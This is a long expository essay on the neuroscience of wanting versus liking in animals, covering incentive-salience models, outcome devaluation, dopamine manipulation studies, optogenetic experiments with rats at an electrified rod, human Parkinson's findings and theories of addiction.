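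The rat was attracted to something it had only ever known as nasty. Dayan and Berridge argue that the lever must have called up the salty taste itself, separately from how bad it had been. If the rat had remembered only that the lever meant something bad, the lever would have kept repelling it. With a representation of saltiness, the brain can work out a new value from what the body needs now. Being attracted to a cue doesn't mean that a rat mistakes it for the reward. In an experiment from the 1970s, hungry rats learned that the arrival of another rat meant food was coming. They approached the other rat and groomed it, but didn't try to eat it.

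In the wild, this ability would save an animal from sampling everything again whenever its needs changed. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find salt.

### A model of the cue's pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, wrote this account down as an equation:

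Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the animal's situation at time t, which in these experiments means that the cue is present. Ṽ(sₜ) is the cue's motivational value, or how strongly it attracts the animal (if positive) or repels it (if negative). rₜ is the learned value of the reward that the cue predicts, which would be positive for sugar and negative for strong salt. κ (kappa) is a positive number representing the animal's current state, and r̃(rₜ, κ) is the reward's value adjusted for that state.

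In the last term, V(sₜ₊₁) is the value the animal has learned to expect from the next situation, sₜ₊₁. The model multiplies this value by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and the cue's pull equals its learned value. An appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt can change the pull of a salt cue without changing the pull of a sugar cue.

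Zhang and colleagues give two ways for κ to adjust the reward. In the multiplicative form, r̃ is κ × rₜ. In the additive form, r̃ is rₜ + log κ. To see the difference, suppose that strong salt has a learned value of −2 and that nothing important follows it, so the last term is zero. With natural logarithms, the salt lever would have these values:

| State | κ | Multiplicative: κ × (−2) | Additive: −2 + log κ |
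|---|---|---|---|
| More salt than usual | 0.2 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Same as in training | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Mild salt appetite | 5 | −10 | −0.4 |
| Strong salt appetite | 20 | −40 | +1.0 |

Multiplying a negative value by a positive κ leaves it negative, so in the multiplicative form, a rat that needed salt badly enough to make κ 20 would flee from the lever twenty times as hard. The additive form instead raises the value by log κ, which is about 3 when κ is 20, and that is enough to make it positive. If something good followed the salt, the last term could make the total positive in either form, but in the multiplicative form a stronger appetite would still make the lever less attractive.

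Keeping the multiplication and letting κ become negative would put the rewards in the wrong order. Suppose mild salt is worth −1 and strong salt −2. If κ were −1, they would become +1 and +2, so the solution the rat had hated most would now be its favorite. When log κ is 3, the additive form gives +2 for mild salt and +1 for strong salt. Both become attractive and the mild one stays ahead, which Zhang and colleagues think is closer to what happens when a need changes an animal's view of a whole group of tastes.

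They keep the multiplicative form for cases in which a reward becomes more or less attractive without changing from bad to good. In this form, κ adjusts only the reward that a cue predicts directly, which has a consequence they could test. Suppose a first cue leads to a second cue, which leads straight to sugar worth 2, and γ is 0.5. When κ is 1, the second cue has a value of 2 and the first has a value of 0.5 × 2, or 1. If a drug raises κ to 3, the second cue's value rises to 6 but the first cue's stays at 1.

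To test this, the researchers trained rats with two cues in a row and recorded from nerve cells in the ventral pallidum. Some rats had received repeated doses of amphetamine, which cause sensitization, a lasting increase in the brain's response. Both sensitization and a single dose of amphetamine on the day of the test shifted the cells' activity toward the second cue, as the model predicts. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cue in their new state. But in untreated rats, the cells responded most to the first cue, which the equation doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues think that these cells normally signal how much a cue predicts, and that dopamine makes them signal "wanting" instead.

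The model summarizes the results better than it explains them. The equation does not determine which form applies, so researchers must already know whether a need will turn something bad into something good. It also does not explain how the brain matches each appetite to the right cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and call the model an incremental step. The rats' behavior in 2013 fitted the additive form, but it would also have fitted many other formulas in which a need can move a value past zero.

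### How an animal learns what a goal is worth

A rat that acts on goal value has to know that pressing a lever produces sugar and how much sugar is worth to it. The standard test of this knowledge is called outcome devaluation. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for a food, then make the food less valuable while the lever is out of reach, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full or by making it sick after it eats. They then return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new about the food during the test. If it presses less than before, it must have been pressing to get the food.

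In a 1981 study, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then repeatedly gave them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes sickness. These rats later pressed the lever less than rats that had been made sick at times unconnected with the pellets.

In their original experiment, however, the rats ate the pellets several times during the sickness training, so they had a chance to find out that the pellets had become disgusting. Balleine and Dickinson later made rats sick only once, straight after a session of pressing for sugar water. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that only rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test pressed less, while those that had no further contact with it pressed as much as ever. Dickinson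 and Balleine wrote elsewhere that rats without this second taste "behaved as though they were ignorant of their aversion".

They call learning from the second taste "incentive learning." The sickness changes how the sugar will taste, but the rat has to taste it again and react with disgust before it treats sugar as a worse goal.

Animals also have to learn when a goal has become better. *Animal emotion* (2018) describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food new to them, then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten the food once while hungry. Similarly, someone who has only ever had soup on warm days might not think of it when they come in from the cold, until they have had it once on a cold day.

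*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes the same pattern across many needs. Hungry rats learned two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, one of which earned sugar water and the other a different food. When the researchers made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had first drunk it while thirsty. Incentive learning also plays a part when the reward is warmth or sex, or when a drug changes what an outcome is worth. Researchers have found it in mice too, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) links it to the orbitofrontal cortex.

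In Burton and Balleine's account of incentive learning, eating produces an emotional response that depends on the animal's current state and is stronger, for example, when the animal is hungry. The animal connects this response with the food's taste, smell and look, and the connection becomes the food's value as a goal, so that value depends on past liking. A rat works for sugar because sugar was good when it last had some, and if the rat's needs have changed since then, the value it gives sugar will be out of date.

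People can often correct an outdated goal without first experiencing it again. Someone who reads that a restaurant has been making its customers ill can decide not to go back without having a bad meal there first. Dayan and Berridge allow that instructions, or a general rule the animal has already learned, could replace that experience. Computer scientists have also designed planning programs that can work out a goal's new value without further experience, so rats' need to taste again is not a limit on planning itself.

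### One need, two kinds of wanting

Incentive salience and goal value can conflict in the same animal. When a rat first becomes short of salt, its only memories of very salty water are bad, so it should see no reason to work for salt, even while a cue for salt attracts it. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats with a new salt appetite did not work harder at actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt in their new state.

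In a 1968 study, however, salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever that had delivered salt, without first tasting salt again. Robinson and Berridge think this happened because the lever was also a distinctive cue for salt, and so attracted the rats directly. They could be right, but almost any lever is both something to press and something to look at. If researchers can choose which role explains a result after seeing it, the explanation is hard to disprove.

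Robert Rescorla raised a similar problem in the early 1990s. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and he made them sick once after they ate one of the foods. They then performed the action that had produced that food less often, even though they hadn't tasted it since. This seemed to show that rats don't need incentive learning.

Balleine and colleagues noticed that their own rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, but Rescorla's cages had no panel. Pressing the lever was therefore the last thing Rescorla's rats did before they ate. Perhaps actions close to the reward depend on the pull of cues, while earlier actions depend on the value of the goal.

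To find out, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned them sugar water, eight rats got the lithium injection immediately. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action much less often than the others, but performed the first just as often.

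In a second experiment, all the rats were sick immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again while the rest had water. Tasting the sugar again made the rats perform the first action less but had no effect on the second. The first action was pressing a lever for half of the rats and pulling a chain for the other half, so the difference between lever and chain doesn't explain the result. The same rat, on the same day, could therefore be less drawn to the last step before the sugar and still work just as hard at the step before that.

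Some evidence suggests that the two processes also differ in the brain. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (Wassum, Ostlund and Balleine, 2011) reports that they depend on dopamine in different ways.

### When cues fail to change

Dayan and Berridge describe several cases in which the pull of a cue does not change with an animal's needs. A cue that predicts food directly usually loses its pull when the food loses its value, but a cue that predicts only another cue often keeps it. In experiments that Peter Holland published in 2004, rats with long training still worked harder when they encountered a cue for a food that had become worthless to them, although they put their heads into the food dish less often.

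Sign-tracking may be another exception. A 2015 study gave its result in its title, *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*. Two other groups found something similar, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) notes that Derman and colleagues have contested the finding. If the finding is right, the rats most strongly attracted to cues are also the slowest to adjust when the reward loses its value.

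Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can make what a cue brings to mind less specific, much as someone who smells cooking may feel hungry without being able to tell what the food is. A cue that once called up a particular taste might come to mean only "something tasty", and sickness after eating one food would then do little to reduce the cue's pull. They expect bodily needs and drugs to change a cue's pull more easily than sickness does, because needs and drugs act more directly on the brain systems that produce "wanting".

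The salt experiment may also be a favorable case. Burton and Balleine describe young rats that ate too little the first time they went without food, and rat pups that didn't look for food when deprived unless they had eaten in that state before. The same was true of thirst and water. An animal may thus have to learn what some needs feel like, and what satisfies them, before those needs can affect how it responds to a cue. Rats seem to value salt when they lack it without first having to learn to, but it would be risky to assume the same for every need of every species.

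### Habit

A habit is a learned link between a situation and a movement. It forms when an animal repeats a rewarded action in the same setting, and it contains no information about the reward. Someone who has moved their kitchen bin may keep carrying rubbish to the old spot for weeks, though they know the bin isn't there.

Researchers usually identify habits by outcome devaluation, which tests whether an animal keeps working for a reward that has lost its value. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained rats for a long time to press a lever that delivered food at unpredictable intervals. When the food lost its value, the rats kept pressing as before. A rat guided by the value of its goal would have slowed down, at least once it had tasted the food again.

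Habit differs from incentive salience in that a habit repeats an old movement, while a cue with a strong pull can produce behavior that the animal has never shown toward it. The rats in the salt experiment had no habit of nibbling the salt lever, because they had only practiced getting away from it. But hunger can strengthen both habits and the pull of cues. Burton and Balleine note that habits, unlike goal-directed actions, respond directly to changes in an animal's needs. So a hungrier animal may work harder without having thought about the food.

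A rat that keeps pressing after its food has lost its value isn't always acting out of habit. It might be a sign-tracker, or it might not have tasted the food since the change. Iguchi and colleagues also found that rats ignored devaluation at the very beginning of training, when they were still pressing unfamiliar levers as well as the one that delivered food.

Suppose a pig keeps pressing a panel for feed that it now leaves in the trough. To find out why, someone could let it taste the feed and then test it again with the trough empty. If the pig stops pressing, it had probably been acting on an outdated goal value. If it continues, habit or the pull of the panel is more likely, and moving the panel or changing how it looks might help to tell which. Goal value has some claim to be the animal's preference because it reflects what the animal has found good, but the test would have to come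 after the pig had tried the feed in its present state. An outdated goal value can't explain why the rat went back to the electrified rod, since the rat had just felt the shock.

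## Experiments that separate wanting from liking

Knowing whether an animal's pursuit can change while its pleasure stays the same helps explain the rat at the electrified rod. Researchers have tested this by removing dopamine, raising it, and stimulating parts of the brain that drive pursuit.

### Rats without dopamine

In Berridge's first dopamine-depletion experiments, in the 1980s, the rats' facial reactions to tastes stayed normal, but this did not prove that their liking was intact. The rats had lost only about 85 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region next to the nucleus accumbens, and nobody had measured dopamine in the accumbens itself, so enough might have remained for pleasure. The facial reactions might also have been brainstem reflexes that no longer depended on how the forebrain judged the taste.

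Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tried to rule out both possibilities. They injected a nerve poison into 28 rats at a point where the dopamine fibers from the midbrain run close together. Every day they left chow and moist baby cereal in the cages, and they used a stomach tube to feed rats that were losing weight. Twelve of the rats were still eating nothing on their own 17 days after surgery, and they report results only for these 12.

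When sugar water ran into their mouths, the twelve rats made as many liking reactions as healthy rats. They made more of these reactions to strong sugar water than to weak, and they gaped at bitter quinine. The sedative diazepam, which normally makes sweet tastes more pleasant to rats, also increased liking reactions in the seven depleted rats that received it.

To test whether the forebrain was still involved, the researchers gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet drink three times and made them sick each time. Rats whose forebrain has been cut off from the face can't learn to dislike a taste this way, but these rats did, so their reactions were probably more than brainstem reflexes.

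The 98 to 99 percent loss of dopamine that Robinson and Berridge report in their later history applies only to the worst-affected rats. On average, the twelve rats lost 90 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 percent in the accumbens. Eight lost more than 98 percent in the neostriatum, but only three lost more than 99 percent in both regions. The evidence that pleasure survives an almost total loss of dopamine therefore comes mainly from these three rats. They showed normal liking reactions to sugar, though slightly more disgust than healthy rats when the sugar solution was weak. All three also learned to gape at the drink that made them sick.

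Rats with this kind of damage will starve with food in front of them, even though they can walk, chew and swallow, at least in some conditions. This suggests that their failure to eat isn't simply an inability to make the movements. The finding that dopamine-blocking drugs leave liking intact was once disputed, because some studies suggested that one of these drugs slowly reduced liking when a taste kept flowing for more than a few minutes. A joint re-examination failed to reproduce the effect. Roy Wise, who had claimed that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, withdrew the claim.

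### More pursuit without more pleasure

An electric current in the lateral hypothalamus can make rats eat eagerly, and they will also work to receive it. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, Margules and Olds (1962) reported that every rat that ate when the current was on also stimulated itself at a high rate when it could. An obvious explanation was that the current made food taste better.

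Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this in 1991 by recording rats' reactions to tastes with the current on and off. As Berridge and Robinson describe the result, the same rats ate avidly while the current was on, but it did not increase their liking reactions and, if anything, they showed more disgust. By contrast, hunger, opioid drugs and a shortage of salt increase both eating and liking.

So a rat can eat more without liking its food more. The experiment doesn't show that the current gave the rats no pleasure, since a rat could enjoy the current without reacting differently to sugar. It is also weak evidence about dopamine, because the current affects many kinds of nerve cells.

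More direct evidence comes from mutant mice whose brains make only 10 percent of the usual amount of a protein that clears dopamine away after nerve cells release it. These mice have about 70 percent more dopamine than normal mice in the fluid around the cells of the striatum, which includes the neostriatum and the accumbens. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña and colleagues (2003) compared twelve of them with twelve normal mice.

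The mutants ate 21 percent more chow in their home cages. The researchers trained the mice to run down an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants left the starting box sooner, paused about a tenth as often on the way and turned back about a fifth as often. They didn't run faster once they were moving, so they seem to have been more focused on the cereal, not more athletic.

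To measure liking, the researchers let the mice drink sugar water at three strengths and filmed their faces for five seconds after each bout of drinking. Both mutant and normal mice made more liking reactions to the strongest solution than to the weakest, so the measure could detect a difference in pleasure. The mutants made no more liking reactions than normal mice at the two lower strengths, and fewer at the highest.

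The mice had to choose to drink, so this test separates "wanting" from liking less cleanly than the usual one, which uses mouth tubes. Three mutants had died when food was withheld for most of each day, and the researchers worried that the mutants would cope badly with surgery to fit the tubes. The mutation also raises dopamine throughout a mouse's life, and the brain may adapt in other ways. But if dopamine produced pleasure directly, mice with so much of it would probably like sugar more than others do, and these mice did not.

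### The rats at the electrified rod

Warlow and colleagues used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into cells of the central amygdala, so that a laser could activate them. Control rats had the same surgery and laser light, but their virus lacked the protein. The rod experiment began with 25 rats that had the protein and 11 controls. The published counts of touches cover 16 of the rats with the protein and 6 of the controls, and some other tests used fewer rats.

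Each rat spent 20 minutes a day in a box with loose bedding on the floor and an electrified rod sticking out from one wall. The laser was on only while the rat was within two centimeters of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then stayed as far from it as they could. Most of them also pushed bedding toward it, which is how rats defend themselves against some threats.

The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Between shocks they hovered over the rod and sniffed it. About two thirds of them nibbled or chewed it each day, so some shocks reached the mouth or tongue. No control rat chewed it.

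The researchers tested whether the laser made rats touch and chew anything in front of them by pairing it with a nearly identical rod that carried no electricity. The stimulated rats touched this rod no more than the controls did and never chewed it. Pairing the laser with a wooden block didn't make them chew the block more either. So the shock must have been part of what attracted the rats to the real rod. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation increases a rat's motivation toward things that already affect it strongly, whether good or bad, and does little for neutral objects.

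The researchers also tested whether rats would climb over an opaque block, 13 centimeters high, to reach the rod. All five stimulated rats in this test did. After each rat touched the rod, the researchers put it back behind the block, and the rats climbed over again, about five times each on average. They took three or four shocks per session. The five control rats climbed over once at most and got no shocks. With such small groups, the difference in climbing was statistically significant but the difference in shocks was not.

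In another test, eight stimulated rats and six controls had heard a sound whenever they were near the rod. The researchers then put them in a new box, with no rod, where they could poke their noses into a hole to hear the sound for four seconds. The stimulated rats poked for this sound over three times as often as for a sound they knew from their home cages. The controls poked much less often and showed no clear preference between the sounds. The sound had accompanied both the laser and the shocks, so it isn't certain which made it attractive.

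On the fourth day at the rod, the researchers left the electricity on but turned the laser off. All the stimulated rats touched the rod at least once, but after the first shock they almost completely stopped chewing it. Seven of the eight approached and touched the rod less than half as often as the day before. They also began pushing bedding at the rod, as the controls had done from the start. Much of the attraction therefore depended on amygdala activity at that moment, and the rats had not simply learned that the rod was good.

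Habit is also a poor explanation, because the rats had never climbed the block before and had to learn a new action to hear the sound. Their behavior looks more like "wanting". Warlow and colleagues add that "wanting what hurts" may differ from wanting to be hurt. The rats examined the rod closely rather than throwing themselves at it, and sometimes held back a paw for a moment, as if to avoid a shock, before a paw or nose came too near.

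### Did the shocks still hurt?

Warlow and colleagues think this may be the strongest demonstration that "wanting" can occur without any liking. They had to infer the lack of liking, because they had no test for pleasure from a rod comparable to the one for pleasure from tastes. Two other findings support this inference. In an earlier study, the same kind of stimulation made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their liking reactions to it. In a different setting, the stimulation made rats more afraid of a shock.

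In this experiment, the shock came through the floor and the rats could not avoid it. Eight stimulated rats and five controls learned that a tone predicted the shock. The stimulated rats later froze for longer at the tone when the laser was on than when it was off. Unlike the controls, they also avoided a scent they had smelled in the shock box. These results suggest that the laser did not make shocks pleasant.

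Measurements of brain activity are less helpful. Fos, a marker of recently active cells, rose in the ventral tegmental area of rats attracted to the rod, as expected if dopamine were involved. But it also rose in parts of the accumbens, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex that contain hedonic hotspots, so these measurements don't show whether the rats felt pleasure.

Stimulated rats startled at their first touch about as often as the controls, which is the most direct sign that the shocks were unpleasant. But the startle may have been a reflex, since these rats usually broke contact within a tenth of a second. It shows that the shock still drove the rats away despite the laser, but not how much the shock hurt or whether the rats were distressed afterward.

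The laser could also have dulled the pain, since the central amygdala helps regulate pain. The stronger fear of the floor shocks is evidence against this, but Warlow and colleagues allow that the mouths of a few rats may have been partly numb. The three rats that worked hardest for the laser on its own also chewed the rod for much longer than the rats that wouldn't work for it. The researchers think it equally possible that these three rats had stronger "wanting".

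The shocks probably still hurt most of the rats, though nobody knows how much. Their return to the rod isn't evidence that the shocks were painless, because the barrier and sound tests show that the rats were strongly motivated to approach it.

### Sugar or cocaine

Warlow and colleagues also used the laser to decide which of two rewards a rat would pursue. Eleven stimulated rats and five controls learned to poke their noses into one hole for a sugar pellet and another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. The laser came on with the sugar for five of the stimulated rats and with the cocaine for the other six. Each test began with two rounds of both rewards, so that the rats had just experienced both. They could then choose between the holes up to ten times, with ten minutes between choices.

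By the fourth day, the stimulated rats chose the reward that came with the laser 87 percent of the time, whichever reward that was. The control rats split their choices about evenly. When only one hole was available, the stimulated rats took about three seconds to use the laser hole and over a minute and a half to use the other. After getting the reward, they kept poking at the hole even though this earned them nothing.

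The rats weren't just working for the laser. When they could turn it on by touching an empty metal spout, only 3 of 10 rats from this experiment and 4 of 19 from the rod experiment did so often. Rats that ignored the spout were as strongly attached to their sugar or cocaine as those that used it.

An observer who didn't know about the laser would have concluded that some of these rats strongly preferred sugar and others cocaine. The rats chose quickly and consistently, as one would expect of a real preference, but the experimenters had decided in advance which reward each rat would favor. Warlow and colleagues did not measure liking in this experiment, so it can't show by itself that pleasure stayed the same. But the earlier study found that this stimulation does not increase liking reactions to sugar, so there is little reason to think that the rats that kept choosing sugar enjoyed it more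 than the others did.

### What people with Parkinson's disease report

People who have lost dopamine cells to Parkinson's disease can say whether sugar still tastes good to them, which rats can't. Sienkiewicz-Jarosz, Scinska and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet liking in patients with Parkinson's disease*, asked 20 patients and 20 healthy people of similar age to rate solutions containing 1 to 30 percent sugar. The two groups found them equally pleasant, and a similar share of each group liked the sweetest one best. The patients were worse at identifying smells, but they rated as many smells pleasant as the healthy people did. The researchers wanted the result repeated in larger groups.

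Other results are more mixed. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review of human studies, describes a study in which patients and healthy people did not differ overall but did differ at higher sugar concentrations. In *A Multisensory Deficit in the Perception of Pleasantness in Parkinson’s Disease*, Utz, Martini and colleagues asked people to rate smells, pictures and sounds. Patients found the pleasant ones less pleasant and the unpleasant ones less unpleasant. This looks more like a general flattening of reactions than a specific loss of pleasure, but it means patients' normal enjoyment of sugar may not extend to everything else.

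There is also some evidence that Parkinson's disease reduces motivation for food. In *Appetitive motivational deficits in individuals with Parkinson's disease*, Shore, Rafal and Parkinson gave people a visual task that included irrelevant pictures of food. According to *When the Scale Drops*, a review of weight loss in the disease, healthy people responded to the food with signs of motivation more often than patients did, although both groups ranked the foods the same way. But another review, *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, notes that patients may crave sweets more than before. Many patients take drugs that raise dopamine, which could explain some of these differences.

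The studies that lowered people's dopamine with a drug or a diet are a more controlled test. They found that this reduces wanting but not liking, even for cocaine and heroin. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, accepts this finding even though Rolls is skeptical that wanting and liking are usually separate.

### Does one value normally drive both?

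Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has spent much of his career recording from monkeys' brains, thinks hunger normally makes an animal pursue food by making the food more rewarding. If so, the food's reward value explains both why the animal pursues it and why the animal enjoys it.

His evidence comes largely from what happens as an animal eats its fill. Cells in a monkey's hypothalamus and orbitofrontal cortex respond to food when the monkey is hungry and stop responding when it has had enough, which is also when it stops reaching for the food. The change can be specific to one food, so after a monkey has had enough glucose, the cells still respond to peanuts. People behave similarly. As they fill up on one food, its pleasantness falls to zero or slightly below, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex falls too. If they are then unexpectedly offered a second course of a different food,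 they find it pleasant and eat more.

This explains ordinary eating well. It also fits the way that hunger and salt need change rats' liking reactions.

The rats liked sugar but would not eat, and the mice pursued cereal more keenly without liking sugar more. These results are hard to explain if one value drives both pursuit and pleasure, because the two should then have risen or fallen together. Rolls accepts that interfering with dopamine can change wanting without changing liking, and that the same may happen in addiction. He regards these cases as departures from how the system normally works, often produced by artificial means. A defender of the distinction can reply that no interference could separate wanting from liking if they were a single process. That is a good reply to the claim that they are the same thing, but Rolls's claim is about how they normally work together.

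Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. The rod is an awkward case because it fits both definitions. The stimulated rats climbed a barrier to reach it and then jumped away from it. Their effort to reach the rod makes it a reward by Rolls's definition, but doesn't show whether they enjoyed it.

Rolls also considers the rodent brain a much poorer guide to the human brain than the macaque brain is. That is a reason to be cautious about the rat experiments, but the studies that lowered people's dopamine support the same conclusion.

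### Is dopamine for effort?

The neuroscientist John Salamone explains dopamine's role differently. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and the use of energy, describes his findings. When animals can eat freely, changing their dopamine does not change which food they prefer. But more dopamine makes them willing to work harder for that food when getting it takes effort. On this view, dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for food rather than how attractive the food is.

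This explains why the mutant mice hesitated less on the way to the cereal. It could also explain why patients with Parkinson's disease rank foods normally but respond to them less. It is a problem for incentive salience, because if dopamine strengthens the pull of the foods an animal likes best, more dopamine should make the animal choose those foods more often even when they are freely available. One possible reply is that animals already take their favorite food most of the time under those conditions, which leaves little room for an increase.

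The effort account has more trouble explaining why the rats starved beside their food, since the food took so little work to get. Salamone could say that even picking up a pellet is too much effort for a rat with almost no dopamine. That may be true, but if every movement counts as effort, it is hard to distinguish an animal that won't make the effort from one that doesn't want the food. The mutant mice also ate more in their home cages, where food was free, though this doesn't show that they changed which food they preferred.

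Effort also can't explain why the laser made some rats fixate on sugar and others on cocaine, because each reward took one nose poke. It doesn't explain why rats approached the electrified rod but took no special interest in the other rod, either. These findings don't decisively test Salamone's view, because the laser acted on the amygdala and would have affected dopamine only indirectly.

The dispute matters less to someone trying to infer an animal's preferences than it does to neuroscientists, because dopamine doesn't produce the pleasure on either view. If Salamone is right, how hard an animal will work for a reward depends partly on its general willingness to make an effort, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the animal values the reward.

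### Is dopamine for learning?

Dopamine could also act as a reward prediction error, and an animal without that signal might fail to pursue food because it can't learn what is worth pursuing. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* supports some role in learning. The study used mice genetically engineered to be unable to make dopamine, which starve even when they have very tasty food. Restoring dopamine in the upper part of their striatum let them learn to act for rewards again.

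But some learning happens without dopamine. The depleted rats learned to dislike a sweet drink, although this doesn't show that they could have learned to like something new. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Siobhan Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) used a T-shaped maze with food in one arm to test mice that could not make dopamine. Without treatment, the mice did not seek the food. According to the review *Dopamine in the Brain*, the researchers therefore gave them caffeine, which made them active without restoring their dopamine. The next day, the researchers gave the mice L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, and the mice already knew where the food was. They had learned the location without dopamine, but needed dopamine to go after the food.

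A learning account can explain the mutant mice more easily. They learned to run straight to the cereal several days sooner than the normal mice, which then caught up. Peciña and colleagues leave open whether extra dopamine helped the mutants learn. However, these mice always have more dopamine, while a prediction error is a brief change at the moment of surprise, and it isn't clear that the mutation makes those brief changes larger. The mice may also have learned faster because they paid more attention to things connected with the food.

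The rats probably learned what went with the rod, and the laser stimulation then made the rod attractive. Learning must have played a part, since the rats worked for the sound with the laser off. Another possibility is that the laser taught them that the rod was good, by falsely signalling that things were going better than expected. But then it should also have taught them to like the rod without electricity, or the spout that turned the laser on, and most rats took little interest in either. A learned value should also have faded gradually, over several shocks, on the day without the laser, but most rats lost much of their interest quickly.

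Dopamine can have more than one function, so evidence that it helps animals learn or make an effort isn't evidence against a role in "wanting". To show that wanting and liking are a single process, a critic would have to explain why changes in dopamine alter pursuit so much but leave liking reactions the same. Neither Salamone's account nor the learning account is meant to explain this.

### Whether they usually come apart

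Researchers have separated wanting from liking in animals with a nerve poison, an electrode, a mutation and a laser. These experiments show that the two can occur separately, but not that this often happens in animals nobody has interfered with.

Rolls and Berridge partly agree about how wanting and liking are related. Berridge and Robinson themselves say that hunger and a need for salt make animals both want and like food more. Animals spend much of the day eating and drinking, so the evidence from both sides suggests that wanting and liking usually rise and fall together in a large part of ordinary behavior.

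Illness can separate wanting from liking without an experiment. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015) conclude in their review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* that people with depression or schizophrenia often have trouble pursuing rewards and learning about them, while some of their conscious enjoyment seems surprisingly intact. Someone with depression might turn down a meal they would have enjoyed. But some patients do enjoy things less. And because these are disorders, they are, like the laser experiments, a poor guide to how often a healthy animal pursues what it doesn't enjoy.

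## Compulsive seeking: when it appears and when it does not

Compulsive seeking is pursuit that continues despite harm or a lack of matching pleasure. Addiction is its best-studied form. To study it, researchers let rats and mice give themselves a drug, then count how many keep taking it despite a penalty. The share varies widely, partly depending on what else the animals can have.

### How drugs could increase "wanting"

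Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 to explain why people return to drugs months after withdrawal has ended, sometimes without expecting to enjoy them much.

The theory starts from sensitization, a lasting change in the brain that repeated, spaced doses of a drug can cause. In the 1980s researchers noticed that some effects of a drug grow with use, while others weaken. Rats that received amphetamine or cocaine at intervals became more active after later doses than after the first, and the drug released more dopamine in their brains. Sensitization can persist for months or years after the final dose in rats and people.

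If dopamine produces "wanting" and not liking, a sensitized animal should want the drug more without enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge think its dopamine system overreacts when the animal meets a drug cue, especially in a place where it has taken the drug before, but isn't overactive all the time. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until the plane is close to landing.

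The theory doesn't require liking to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the belief that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Other people say they get little pleasure from a drug they still want.

Some of the best human evidence comes from drugs for Parkinson's disease. Patients who don't take medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. But up to 45 percent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more of the dopamine-raising drug L-dopa than their doctors prescribed, even visiting several neurologists to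 get it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

Most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Robinson and Berridge say 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin do, and fewer than 4 percent of people who receive opioids for pain develop a problem. They think genes, sex, hormones and past stress make some individuals sensitize more easily. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a rat doesn't become compulsive, a defender of the theory can say it never sensitized, unless someone has measured its sensitization separately.

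### Timing and uncertainty

Sensitization depends on the timing of drug use as well as the amount. In early experiments, rats could take cocaine for one to three hours a day. Critics argued that only rats with six or more hours of daily access developed anything like addiction, and that these rats showed no sensitization. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use also produces tolerance, which hides the sensitization for the first days or weeks after the drug stops. When researchers waited 30 days before testing rats with long daily access, they found sensitization.

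People who use cocaine mostly binge and pause. To imitate this, researchers designed intermittent access, in which a rat can take cocaine freely for a short time and then has to wait, so the level of cocaine in its brain repeatedly rises and falls. Rats on this schedule show more sensitization and more addiction-like behavior than rats with either short or long continuous sessions.

Unpredictable rewards can have a similar effect without any drug. A cue that leads to food half the time attracts rats more than one that always does. Uncertain food rewards also make rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later. A pig might spend more time at a feeder that works half the time than at a reliable one. Anyone who measured preference by time at each feeder would then conclude that the pig preferred the unreliable one.

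### Animals that stimulate their own brains

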